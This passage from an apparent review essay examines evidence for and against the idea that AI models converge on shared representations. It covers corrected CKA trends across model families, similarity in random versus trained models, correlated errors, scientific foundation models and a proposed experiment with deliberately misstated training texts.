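Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They point out that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair in which the models are most alike. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.30, so its corrected score is 0.29. A larger one has a CKA of 0.60 with the same vision model, but one of its layers spreads items over so many dimensions that the threshold is 0.50. Its corrected score is 0.20, so the correction reverses the trend.

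Shi and colleagues measured this in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, so the trend remained. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

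That seems right, but their results still don't support the original claim. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so taking the maximum over layers isn't the whole problem. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in the study, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preprocessing can matter even more. When Shi and colleagues skipped a step that caps extreme activations, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the agreement on neighbours, which both sides accept, is less certain than it looks.

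A third group thinks the important distinction is between relations and distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap generally grew with capability even after Gröger's correction, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, although the measure is supposed to capture global structure. The same problem appears in the four-item example, where the image model's network runs cat–dog–car–truck and the text model's runs dog–cat–truck–car. They share two of three links, cat–dog and car–truck, both of which neighbour overlap had already counted.

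### Models that agree most where they fail

The hypothesis suggests that models should be most alike where they represent the world well. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process a question in similar ways and then differ in how they reach an answer.

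They were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). The difference was clear in science and misconceptions, negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

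Their finding that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis is that models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design, and training made them less similar. Usama and Chang used raw CKA without a shuffled baseline, but different chance levels are unlikely to explain these results, because neighbour overlap, which has a low and predictable chance level, was also higher for random models (0.592 against 0.435) and for hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

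These comparisons show that a high similarity score is not evidence that models understand something. They do not directly test Huh and colleagues' claim that more capable trained models are more alike than less capable ones.

### Whether alike means accurate

Even if representations converge, they could converge on something false. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a classic example from the philosophy of mind, in which an internal state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or correctly represents "a dog or a badly lit horse". Similarity scores have the same limitation, because two models that make the same mistake look as alike as two that are both right. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a weaker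 claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Shared training text could instead explain why larger models' representations are more alike. Suppose most web pages give an outdated length for a river. Two large models that learn those pages well will both learn the same wrong length. A small model that learns them badly will be less similar to either, and might be closer to the truth by luck. Similarity would then grow with scale because larger models reproduce the same errors more accurately.

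The amount of data does seem to affect how alike models' representations are. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, have more similar representations of common words than of rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that appears four times as often has half the noise. More data about a word would therefore make models' representations of it more alike, whether or not what people write about it is true.

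Models' answers also give some direct evidence of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong.

In that 2025 paper, the rate was higher for more accurate models and for pairs with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But models can make similar mistakes without sharing a false picture of the world. If a bridge opened in 1937 and the wrong options are 1936, 1850 and 1790, two models that represent the date only roughly may both choose 1936. An error in the answer key would also make models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake.

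Researchers can more easily check whether models with similar representations are also accurate in the sciences, where they can calculate the right answers. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's. Weak models' representations differed from one another, and sharing training data made models more alike than sharing a design did. On molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models did badly, but their representations were very similar and lacked the same key information. One model predicted the energies of small molecules well, even though it represented them differently from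 the other strong models.

An experiment could test the two explanations by training models on texts with different mistakes. Researchers could write two collections of text about the same invented country, each misstating the positions of different towns but including enough indirect evidence, such as journey times, for a model to work out the true positions. They would then train models of increasing size on each collection. If models converge on reality, those trained on different collections should become more alike as they grow, and their maps should approach the true one even for the misstated towns. If they converge on their data, models trained on the same collection should become more alike, but the two groups should continue to disagree about those towns.

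None of these studies ran such a test. Huh and colleagues came closest when they compared models with human colour perception. They derived one arrangement of colours from the words that appear near colour names in text, and another from the colours that appear together in images. Both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive, and they cite earlier work in which the match for text improved with model size. But people rarely describe colours wrongly, just as captions rarely call a cat a truck, so both explanations predict agreement in these cases.
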